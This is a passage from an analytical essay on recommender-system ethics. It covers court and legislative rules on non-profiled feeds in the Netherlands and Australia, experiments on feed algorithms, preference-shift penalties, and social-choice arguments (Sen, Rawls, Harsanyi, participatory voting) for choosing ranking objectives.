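Facebook and Instagram already had chronological feeds, but the apps switched users back to the profiled feed. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025 (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). It then sued Meta in Amsterdam, using a fast-track procedure because the Netherlands was to hold an election on 29 October.

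The District Court ruled on 2 October 2025, and CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* describes its findings. Instagram users on an iPhone could switch feeds from the "For You" label at the top, which the court found sufficient. On Android, the switch was hidden behind the logo. Facebook users had to open a menu to find the chronological feed, and Reels, Facebook's short videos, had no unprofiled feed. The court also held that switching users back whenever they closed the app or moved to another part of it was a "dark pattern", a design that misleads users or wears them down. Article 25 of the DSA forbids such designs.

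The judge gave Meta two weeks to comply with two orders, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta had to keep a user's choice of feed in place across sections and sessions, and make the unprofiled option easy to find on the screens where it had not been. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that freedom to choose a recommender is "fundamental to the exercise of freedom of information gathering". Making people choose again every time they open the app causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

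Meta argued that the orders should lapse after the election and that it would need six to twelve months to comply. Fabbri points out that if both arguments were accepted, Meta would never have had to comply. An appeal court then suspended enforcement until 31 December, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, so Dutch voters still had the old design on election day.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders on 10 March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because Meta would have reached the old maximum in 50 days (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). Meta had by then withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the DSA, but it still disagrees and told Reuters that it would fight the case in full proceedings (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*). It has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which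 will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Bits of Freedom wrote in August that Meta now seems to comply with every order (*Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta*, 2026). The changes apply only to users in the Netherlands.

The orders leave Meta some room to make the unprofiled feed unattractive. Bits of Freedom complained that people who chose it lost direct access to functions such as private messages. The appeal judges did not rule on this complaint because the group had not attached a legal claim to it.

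### Australia's law

Australia's parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care Bill on 25 November 2026. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, platforms will have to let users over 16 choose which feed they see when they open the app, and respect that choice. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) adds that platforms must notify new and existing users, who can keep personalised recommendations or choose a feed from the friends and creators they follow.

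AFP's *Australia parliament backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech* reports that the law takes effect in 12 months. It gives the communications minister the power to specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work, but much of this detail is still missing. The wider law also makes companies responsible for protecting minors from harmful content, much as the Commission demands of TikTok. The maximum fine for breaching the duty of care is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Australia's conservative opposition argued that such penalties would push platforms to restrict lawful speech. This objection applies more to the rules on harmful content than to the choice of feed.

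### What the rules specify

Both sets of rules constrain the menu that a platform offers and say nothing about which item on the menu is best. For the DSA, as the Dutch court reads it, an engineer could write the specification as two conditions:

- At least one feed f on the menu satisfies order(f, h) = order(f, h′), where h and h′ are any two profiles of the same user's tastes and behaviour.
- The feed that opens today is the one the user last chose.

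The first condition resembles a ban on an input, but it applies to only one feed, and the user decides whether to open it. Neither condition mentions engagement, welfare or exposure. A platform can keep maximising viewing time in its main feed and still comply, even if nobody leaves that feed.

The Australian plan defines the alternative feed by where its posts come from, while Article 38 defines it by the data its ranking may use. A feed can therefore meet one definition but not the other.

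| Alternative feed | Meets Article 38 | Fits the Australian description |
|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | Yes | Yes |
| Followed accounts, sorted by each user's predicted clicks | No | Apparently yes |
| Most popular posts in the country | Probably | No |

The feed in the middle row could bring back much of what people wanted to escape. GeekRadar notes that the Australian plan does not specify the order of the posts, so the minister's rules will have to set it.

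The rules aren't neutral, because somebody must decide which feed users get if they never choose. The DSA lets platforms start them on the profiled feed. An Australian who gets a prompt has to think about the choice at least once, which probably matters more than where the button is. Demand for feeds without profiling may still be modest. The Standard cites a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could.

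### What happens when people switch

Like a right to choose a newspaper, a right to choose a feed doesn't depend on proof that the chosen feed is better. Evidence about switching feeds can still show how much the right is worth to the people who use it.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% used the chronological one, so the team could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with an asterisk for results significant at the 5% level.

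| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2* | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7* | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5* | −1.0 |
| Were unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4* | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7* | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist's account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

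Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back. The group that switched it off was drawn from a sample three times as large, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected a reversal of the same size. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off, which may be why they found no political effects.

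Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional media. People who saw more posts from conservative activists started to follow them and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, so their chronological feeds still included posts from accounts they had found through the algorithm.

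This explanation is plausible, but the team randomised people only within each starting group. Those who had already chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who stayed with the default, and may simply be easier to influence with an unfamiliar feed. X has also changed its algorithm many times since 2023.

If the explanation is correct, a right to leave the algorithmic feed helps someone who has used it for years less than a right to avoid it from the start would have. The Australian plan to ask new users therefore has an advantage. Long-time users would also need help clearing out the accounts they follow, which neither law seems to provide.

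Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, party loyalty or hostility between the parties, so the experiment doesn't show that either feed is better for people. Whether a shift to the right is harmful depends on one's politics, but people of any party could object that a company's ranking caused it without their knowledge.

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, says that unranked feeds leave users less satisfied. In remarks quoted by Social Media Today, he describes repeated tests in which some people were happy with such a feed and others forgot they were in it. But on average, he says, people used Instagram less and less over time and reported being less happy with it. Their friends then received fewer likes, comments and messages, and used Instagram less too.

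Mosseri gives no figures in these remarks, and Meta earns more when people stay longer. But the claim could easily be true and still not count against a right to choose. Suppose an unranked feed makes 20% of users better off by 2 units each and the other 80% worse off by 1. If Instagram puts everybody on it, average welfare falls by 0.4, which is the change an experiment that assigns feeds would measure. If users choose for themselves and choose well, only the 20% switch and average welfare rises by 0.4, which is the kind of change the Dutch and Australian rules are meant to bring about.

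Users who forgot which feed they were in are a problem for the second calculation, because a setting that never resets preserves forgotten choices as well as considered ones. The effect on friends also matters. One person's switch can make the app duller for those who didn't switch, though people who stay on Instagram only because everyone else does might welcome less activity.

### Reachability and stability

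Choosing between two feeds gives people crude control, and those who keep personalised recommendations can differ in how much control they have over what they are shown. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) propose two ways to measure this control in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*.

Reachability is what a user can bring into her recommendations by changing her own behaviour. For user i and item j, it is

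reach(i, j) = max over f of P(the system recommends j to i | i rates her recommendations by rule f)

Here f is a rule for how a user would rate whatever the system shows her, and the maximum is over all such rules. Suppose a woman whose feed is full of football wants to see cello recordings. If no way of rating football videos can raise the chance of a cello recording above 1%, her reachability for it is 0.01. Earlier versions of the measure covered only one step. Sharma and colleagues extend it to several rounds, because each rating changes what she gets to rate next. If she can raise the chance to 10% after one round and 40% after five, her five-round reachability is 0.40. A backward-looking version measures what she would be seeing now if she had rated past recommendations differently.

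Stability concerns how much other people can change a user's feed. The auditor keeps the first user's behaviour fixed, lets another user change their ratings to alter the first user's recommendations as much as possible, and measures the change. A system is stable if the change is small. Stability matters wherever someone, such as a seller with many fake accounts, gains from manipulating strangers' recommendations.

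Sharma and colleagues compared two common designs, matrix factorisation and a recurrent neural network. Matrix factorisation describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by combining the two lists. A recurrent neural network processes a user's ratings in the order she gave them. On average, matrix factorisation gave users more reachability but less stability, possibly because a design that adjusts readily to a user's own ratings also adjusts readily to other people's.

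Two designs can't show that the aims always conflict. A chronological feed serves both aims well for any account the user has heard of, because she can add the account by following it and strangers' ratings can't push it out. But the feed gives her no way to reach good posts by people she has never heard of, and one followed account that posts every ten minutes can crowd out the others.

The main weakness of reachability is that it measures what a user could do if she knew the best strategy and had the patience to carry it out. By that standard, Facebook's old design was almost perfect, since anyone could get a chronological feed by going through the menu. The Dutch court objected to the effort this took. An auditor could measure that effort by counting actions. If a feed takes three taps to find and the app resets ten times a day, a user needs 30 taps a day to keep it, compared with three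 taps once if the app remembers her choice. Value sliders also reduce the effort, because a user can say what she wants instead of working out which ratings would produce it.

### Preferences that the feed has changed

Even a user with full control over her feed chooses according to preferences that the feed may have changed. The risk grows when engineers train a system to maximise engagement over months instead of predicting the next click, because the system can increase engagement by shifting people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating these shifts before a company deploys a recommender and penalising them during training.

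They begin by training a model on records of past users to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compare the prediction with "safe shifts", changes that the designer considers acceptable. In simplified form, the objective becomes

maximise Σₜ [ engagementₜ − ν · d(uₜ, sₜ) ]

Here uₜ is the user's predicted preferences at time t, sₜ is the preferences she would have under the safe baseline, d is the distance between them, and ν is the weight of the penalty. In simulations, recommenders trained with this kind of penalty avoided manipulating users and still produced engagement. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could check their true preferences, which no platform can do with real users.

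The result then depends on the baseline. Suppose a user gives 20% of her attention to celebrity gossip in January, and the model predicts 60% by December under a new recommender. Suppose also that this recommender produces 30 more units of engagement than one that would keep her at the baseline, and that the penalty is one unit per percentage point of shift.

| Baseline for December | Gossip under the baseline | Penalty | Net result |
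|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes in January | 20% | 40 | −10 |
| Her tastes without the recommender | 35% | 25 | +5 |
| Her tastes under the company's current recommender | 55% | 5 | +25 |

If people's tastes in January are the baseline, any later change counts as harm, even when a teenager discovers chess through a recommendation. The current recommender is the easiest baseline to measure, but using it leaves out any harm that system has already done.

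Carroll and colleagues suggest the middle option, how users would change without the system's interference. It fits the idea of manipulation best, but nobody observes it. "Without the recommender" could mean a chronological feed, a different app or an evening with friends, whose tastes also come partly from recommenders. The model's training data also comes from people who were already using a recommender.

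The X experiment shows how much this can matter. A designer who took the chronological feed as the baseline and tested it on people used to the algorithm would find almost no shift in their political priorities, and would conclude that the algorithm was harmless. The same test on people used to the chronological feed would find a shift of nearly five points. (These are political attitudes and not tastes in content, but the problem is the same.)

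Distance from a baseline also doesn't show how a user changed. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. A good documentary may persuade one user to care about farming, while a thousand clips wear another down. If both users move equally far from the baseline, the penalty is the same.

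A designer could let users set the baseline themselves, for example by asking them which of their interests they would like to see grow. This would extend the right to choose a feed to cover the feed's influence on the user. It would work best for people who answer before they start using the recommender, because it may already have changed the preferences of someone who has used it for several years.

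## The same ranking problem under competing objectives

The same posts can be ranked differently depending on whether the objective is users' welfare, creators' exposure or the right to choose a feed. With a small invented example, we can calculate the differences and see who is worse off under each ranking.

### Three users and two creators

Three users each have one place in their feed, and creators A and B each have one post that could fill any of these places. Users 1 and 2 value A's post at 1 and B's at 0.8. User 3 gets less out of the platform and values A's post at 0.5 and B's at 0.4. The system can show a user different posts on different visits, so a creator can receive a fraction of a place. In the last row of the table, user 1 has chosen a chronological feed, and B has posted more recently than A.

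| Rule | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User total | Exposure of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest user total | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 and 0 |
| Exposure by merit | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.4 | 2.33 | 1.67 and 1.33 |
| Equal exposure | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Equal exposure, user 3 protected | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Largest user total, with user 1's chronological feed | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2 and 1 |

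A utilitarian objective that counts only users' welfare shows everyone creator A's post. Creator B then has no audience, although every user values B's post 80% as much as A's. Maximin and prioritarian objectives give the same ranking if they also count only users, because every user can have their favourite. In this example, the choice among these three objectives affects the ranking only if they also count creators' interests.

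Under the merit rule, A's total value to users is 2.5 and B's is 2, so B should get 2/4.5 of the three places, or 1.33. The system assigns B's places in the way that reduces total utility least. Showing B instead of A lowers utility by 0.1 for user 3 and by 0.2 for either of the others, so user 3 always sees B, and users 1 and 2 each see it on one visit in six. User 3 started with the least utility, yet she loses 20% of it, while the other two each lose about 3%. Equal exposure has the same effect on her, and users 1 and 2 each see B on one visit in four.

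To protect user 3, the designer has to give all of B's 1.5 places to users 1 and 2, who then see B on three visits out of four. This lowers the total by 0.3 instead of 0.2. This ranking maximizes the welfare function of Do and colleagues if the designer requires equal exposure and sets the users' exponent to −1. With an exponent of 0, every user would see B half the time, for a total of 2.25. The product rule from fair division multiplies the creators' impacts rather than the users' utilities. Under this rule, A has an impact of 1.25 and B has an impact of 1, which also total 2.25. Any division of the places among the users that produces those two impacts satisfies the rule equally well.

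User 3 would lose the least only because her recorded values are half as large as the other users'. If the system inferred those values from behaviour, she may simply press "like" half as often. If engineers rescale the values so that everybody's favourite counts as 1, hers become 1 and 0.8, and the system no longer has a reason to place the burden of B's exposure on her. Who bears that burden therefore depends on a choice of scale that the engineers may have made for technical reasons.

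User 1's chronological feed lowers the total to 2.3, as equal exposure does, but the loss falls on the person who exercised the right. It may not be a loss, since the estimate of 0.8 could be wrong or user 1 could value having control. B also gains a place, but only because of when B posted.

The table also leaves out everyone who isn't a user or a creator. If A's post were hostile to one party's voters and B's were not, a designer who wanted less polarisation might show everyone B's post, for a total of 2, and justify the worse user experience by its benefits to society.

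### Sen's liberal paradox

A right can lower the total, but rights can also conflict with the much weaker Pareto principle, under which society should rank one outcome above another if everybody prefers the first. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that, if people may have any preferences, no rule for making social choices can always satisfy both this principle and a very modest demand for liberty. The demand is that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes.

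Sen's example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that many people once considered obscene. One person, Prude, would like nobody to read it. If someone must, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would be even more pleased to see Prude have to read it. Their preferences, from best to worst, are:

- **Prude:** nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
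- **Lewd:** Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

A society that respects both people's liberty and the Pareto principle has to accept three rankings:

1. Lewd decides between reading the book and leaving it unread, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
2. Prude has the same right, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
3. Both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the Pareto principle ranks it higher.

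Together these rankings form a circle. Whichever outcome society chooses, one of its own principles ranks another outcome above it.

Deciding who sees a video is much like deciding who reads a book. A platform can show the video to both people, which adds a fourth outcome but doesn't remove the paradox. Suppose Lewd likes this outcome best and Prude likes it least, and their other preferences stay the same. Because Prude has the right to keep the video out of his own feed, "only Lewd sees it" must rank above "both see it", so the new outcome is ruled out as well. If each man controls his own feed, only Lewd sees the video, although both would have preferred that only Prude did.

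The paradox depends on people having preferences about what others see. These are common on social media, where many partisans would gladly skip a story about the other side's scandal if they knew the other side would read it.

A platform could count only people's preferences about their own feeds, as X's formula already does. Prude's wish to keep the video from Lewd would then have no influence, and letting each man choose for himself would satisfy every preference that counts. But the platform would also ignore a man's objection to a post that falsely accuses him of burglary, even though he has a strong interest in whether other people see it. To distinguish his complaint from Prude's, the platform would need a view about which posts harm people.

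Another way out is to let people trade their rights. Prude could agree to watch the video on condition that Lewd doesn't, and both would get an outcome they prefer. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a weaker version of the liberty condition that allows such agreements. This approach would be hard to use on a platform, because millions of strangers can't negotiate over each other's feeds and Lewd could break the agreement by watching the video on another app.

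The platform could instead follow the Pareto principle and overrule both men's settings, putting the video in Prude's feed and hiding it from Lewd. Both prefer this result to the one they would get by choosing freely, but the app would be doing the opposite of what each had asked for. Few users would trust a setting that the platform ignores whenever it calculates that they would all prefer something else.

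A more attractive option applies the Pareto principle to rules rather than to single cases. Prude and Lewd might agree in advance that each person should control his own feed. The rule then holds even when both would welcome an exception. This fits laws such as the Digital Services Act, which give people control over their feeds, but it means accepting some results that everybody likes less.

In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argues that asking whether Prude or Lewd has the stronger feelings doesn't resolve the conflict. Comparing people's welfare helps with Kenneth Arrow's earlier impossibility theorem about combining individual preferences into a social ranking, but it doesn't help here. Lewd's claim to choose for himself rests on the choice being personal, however strongly Prude feels about it, and the Pareto principle applies whenever everyone agrees, however strong their feelings. Sen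 thinks each principle has to limit the other, and that society should consider which priorities people themselves endorse. If Prude wishes that Lewd wouldn't watch the video but believes that Lewd's viewing is none of his business, Prude's own political values give a reason to ignore his wish.

A platform could ask users about both their wishes and their values, but it would still have to decide what to do when users' values differ. The slider and survey systems mainly record what users want in their own feeds, so they don't collect information about their values.

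Sen also distinguishes two aspects of liberty. One is the opportunity to achieve what we would choose in our private lives, and the other is control over the choice itself, whatever the result. If a platform reliably guessed which post user 1 would choose and showed it to her, she would have the opportunity but not the control. The chronological feed gives her control, but a table of utilities can't show the value of having it. Sen warns against considering only one aspect. If a platform's settings are so confusing that users rarely get what they want, leaving them in charge doesn't do enough for their liberty.

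### Harsanyi, Rawls and the veil of ignorance

People who agree on a fair method for choosing an objective may still disagree about which objective it supports. In the best-known method, Rawls's original position, people choose from behind a "veil of ignorance" about who they will be. The economist John Harsanyi used the same method but reached a different conclusion.

Harsanyi assumes that the person choosing has an equal chance of being anyone. Their expected welfare is then the average of everybody's welfare, and a rational person picks whatever makes it highest. People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance have no basis for estimating how likely they are to end up in any position, and Rawls thinks they would protect the worst one.

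Suppose two designers have agreed that A and B must have equal exposure and are choosing between the two rankings in the table that provide it. Both imagine that they could be any of the three users. One ranking gives an average of 0.77 and a minimum of 0.4, and the other, which protects user 3, gives an average of 0.73 and a minimum of 0.5. Although the designers agree about every fact in the example and neither makes an arithmetical mistake, the designer who follows Harsanyi picks the first ranking and the one who applies maximin picks the second.

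In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (2018), Moehler argues that whether to allow probabilities behind the veil is a question of political philosophy, not a question about rational choice under uncertainty that a better decision theory could resolve. Harsanyi assigns equal probabilities to express an ideal of impersonality, in which everyone's utility goes into one total. Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality.

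Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also separates maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty. He calls them "two very different things" and says his reasons for the first are completely independent of the second. A platform therefore couldn't refute him with a survey showing that its users are happy to take risks.

The argument for caution behind the veil is stronger when the stakes are high. Someone who doesn't know their place in society has good reason not to gamble with a basic standard of living. A drop in user 3's enjoyment of her feed from 0.5 to 0.4 matters much less, so a designer could accept Rawls's reasoning about society and still choose the higher average here.

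The designers must also decide whose positions they could turn out to occupy behind the veil. If they could only be users and there is no rule about exposure, Harsanyi's reasoning and maximin both lead to showing everyone A. If they could also be creator B, having no audience might look like the worst position. To compare it with user 3's position, they would need a common unit for a creator's exposure and a user's enjoyment, which the veil doesn't provide.

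### Fixed priorities and weights

People who share a method may still end up with different objectives, so a platform also needs a procedure for deciding between them. The simplest is to put the principles in a fixed order. Suppose a platform honours users' choice of feed first, gives creators equal exposure second, and then maximises the user total within those constraints. User 1's chronological feed gives B one place. B needs another half a place, and showing B to user 3 on half of her visits provides it with the smallest loss to the user total, which is then 2.25.

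A fixed order of principles is easy to publish, and outsiders can check whether the company follows it. It also doesn't require the company to decide how much rights, exposure and enjoyment are worth relative to each other. But a higher principle always overrides a lower one when they conflict, however much is at stake. If every user valued B's post at zero, the equal-exposure rule would still give B half of all places, and the user total would fall from 2.5 to at most 1.5.

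Higher principles can also make lower ones impossible to satisfy. If user 2 chooses a chronological feed too, B gets two of the three places, and no ranking can give the creators equal exposure. A fixed order of principles at least makes clear that the exposure rule is the one to violate. The platform would still need to specify whether to get as close to equal exposure as possible, which would mean showing A to user 3.

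Weights give every principle some influence, but a small change in a weight can cause a large change in exposure. Suppose the system adds a bonus to a user's score whenever it shows B. If the bonus is below 0.1, nobody sees B. Between 0.1 and 0.2, user 3 sees only B and the others see only A. Above 0.2, everyone sees only B. Equal exposure is possible only at exactly 0.2, and only if ties are broken to produce it. A concave function of exposure avoids these jumps because each additional user who sees B adds less to the objective than the one before.

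A penalty in the sum also can't replace a side constraint. If the penalty for overriding user 1's choice of feed is 0.1, the system will override her choice, because showing A instead of B raises her predicted utility by 0.2.

### Letting the people affected vote

Somebody has to choose the order or the weights, and the people a ranking affects have an obvious claim to take part. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tested a way to involve them at 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit that collects food nearing its expiry date from shops and other donors. For each donation, a staff member chooses a charity to receive it, and a volunteer drives the food there.

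This is a ranking problem in which charities compete for donations instead of attention. When Lee and colleagues began, 20% of the charities were receiving 70% of the donations, mainly because the organization's staff often made the most convenient choice. The organization wanted to share food more fairly but feared that this would mean longer drives. Shops with food to give are often in wealthy areas, so sending each donation to the nearest charity would save volunteers' time but could favour charities that need the food less.

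The project lasted a year and began with 23 participants: staff, volunteers, donors and people who worked at the charities. The researchers described each possible match by eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area, and how long ago the charity had last received food. Each participant then went through several steps:

1. They answered 40 to 50 questions that asked which of two invented charities should receive a donation. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight the person gave each factor.
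2. Those who continued wrote their own scoring rule for the same factors.
3. They saw how well both models predicted their answers to 50 new questions, and chose the model that represented them better.

Of the fifteen people who completed all the steps, ten chose the model that the software had learned from their answers and five chose the rule they had written. Lee and colleagues found that the two methods could bring out different views in the same person. One staff member's written rule favoured poor areas, but her answers gave more weight to travel time. She chose the learned model because it matched what she thought mattered in practice. A shelter director chose his written rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought that policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. The gap between stated and revealed preferences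 therefore appears even when people give their views on fairness.

When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks every eligible charity, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda rule. If there are m charities, the one in place k of a ranking gets m − k points. For example, if one model ranks three charities a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then b gets 3 points, a gets 2 and c gets 1. The system shows the twelve highest-scoring charities to a member of staff, who makes the final decision.

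All but one participant thought people's influence should depend on their role. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the staff, 24% to the charities, 19% to the volunteers and 11% to the donors. Since there were three staff members and eight people from charities, each staff member's vote counted about five times as much as that of someone from a charity. Participants mostly justified this by saying that the staff knew the whole operation.

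Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 past donations. The table compares its choices with those the staff had made. The Gini index here runs from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Staff's choices | Participants' models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the half of charities that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
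| Median distance from donor to charity | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models shared food more equally, sent more of it to poor areas and shortened the typical trip. The expected conflict between fairness and efficiency had less effect than the staff's habits, such as remembering the charities they had recently helped. A platform may also be able to improve its ranking for everyone before it has to decide whose interests to sacrifice.

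The test provides less evidence about voting itself, because any formula that considers every charity would avoid the staff's memory lapses, and a single engineer's formula might have done as well. Choosing charities at random gave a Gini index of 32, a more equal distribution than the vote produced, though it didn't favour the charities in greatest need. The system also ran only on past records, so the results don't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips it proposed.

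The stronger evidence for participation comes from what people learned and what they thought of the process. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about travel time, but the volunteers' models varied widely. All the participants who discussed the finished system said that including several groups made it seem fairer and more trustworthy. But one volunteer lost some trust in the organisation when she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. She still thought the algorithm was fair because everyone had helped build it.

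People who agree to vote may still disagree about who should have a vote. Nobody who ate the donated food took part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually knew nothing about how the food arrived and that the organisation didn't have their contact details, so charity workers spoke for them. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) user*, call such people downstream stakeholders, because someone else uses the recommendations to make choices that affect them. When a system recommends children's books to teachers, for example, the children are downstream. Upstream stakeholders include songwriters who earn royalties when a service recommends another artist's recording. On a large platform, these groups could easily outnumber the users who receive the recommendations.

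Voting also doesn't remove the need for weights. Suppose the three users and two creators from the first example vote purely out of self-interest between the largest user total and equal exposure. All three users and creator A prefer the largest total, and only creator B prefers equal exposure. With one vote each, the largest total wins by 4 to 1. Even if B's vote counts for 3.5, the largest total wins by 4 to 3.5.

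Adding another option can then change the winner. Suppose the organisers also put equal exposure with protection for user 3 on the ballot, and split the points whenever a voter is indifferent. Under the Borda rule, equal exposure gets 7.75 points, the largest user total gets 7.5 and the new option gets 7.25. Equal exposure now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the original two options and the new one came last. Whoever writes the ballot therefore has some control over the result. If a platform ranked posts this way, people could try to exploit the effect by posting near-copies of each other's work.

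Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule partly for its other attractive properties. Moving an option up somebody's list never hurts that option, and if two separate groups elect the same option, it also wins when they vote together. Unlike the self-interested voters in the example, their participants said which charity *should* receive the food, so a volunteer could vote for a charity that meant a longer drive. A platform that asked users which posts they wanted to see would learn their preferences about their own feeds. To learn what they think is fair, it would have to ask what share of attention new creators should get, or how much worse a feed may become for someone like user 3.

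Even voters who try to be fair may want to limit someone else's rights. If users 2 and 3 considered chronological feeds bad for creators, they could outvote user 1 and take hers away. A platform that regards the choice of feed as a right has to exclude that choice from the vote.

### Designing the system with the people it affects

Voters choose among options that someone else has written. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, want users, creators and others to take part earlier, as co-designers who help decide what a recommender is for and how to judge it. They say that designers usually come up with an idea, test it on existing data and perhaps show it to a few users. The designers then release it to part of the audience and measure clicks, viewing time or purchases. Users can affect the result only through behaviour that the designers have chosen to measure.

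Co-design grew out of the Scandinavian labour movement, where trade unions wanted workers to have a say in the technology their employers introduced. In a typical project, designers and participants meet in workshops to tell stories about their work, build rough models and try out ideas before anyone writes software. Co-design's early supporters were openly concerned with power, and Ekstrand and colleagues want recommender designers to share this concern as well as adopt the workshops.

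In the three-user example, participants in a workshop might reject the choice between A and B and propose options that a vote between the table's five rows could not produce. User 3 values neither post above 0.5, so the platform may need a third creator more than a better rule for dividing her attention. B might prefer a page for new creators to occasional appearances in the feeds of people who would rather see A.

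Workshops are slow and reach few people, and those who attend may not resemble those who don't. Nearly all the food-donation participants were white, for example, because the researchers relied on volunteers. Burke and colleagues also note that platforms may discourage creators from learning how a system works, because some would misrepresent their items to gain a better position. But a musician needs to know roughly what raises a song's position in a ranking to help redesign it.

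A company can take a smaller step by evaluating its recommender from several groups' points of view without changing the objective. Burke and colleagues point out that this is possible even for a system designed to serve only its users. For a music service, the evaluation could include artists' royalties and ticket sales at concert venues as well as listeners' ratings. The usual research datasets contain little or no information about anyone but the users, so the company or an outside auditor would have to collect that information.

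Co-design may reduce a conflict by finding options that suit more people, but it has no rule of its own for settling the disagreements that remain. If the platform can't find a third creator for user 3, somebody has to decide whether she or the other two users should give up places to B. The company will make that decision unless the participants agreed on a procedure beforehand and the company promised to follow it.
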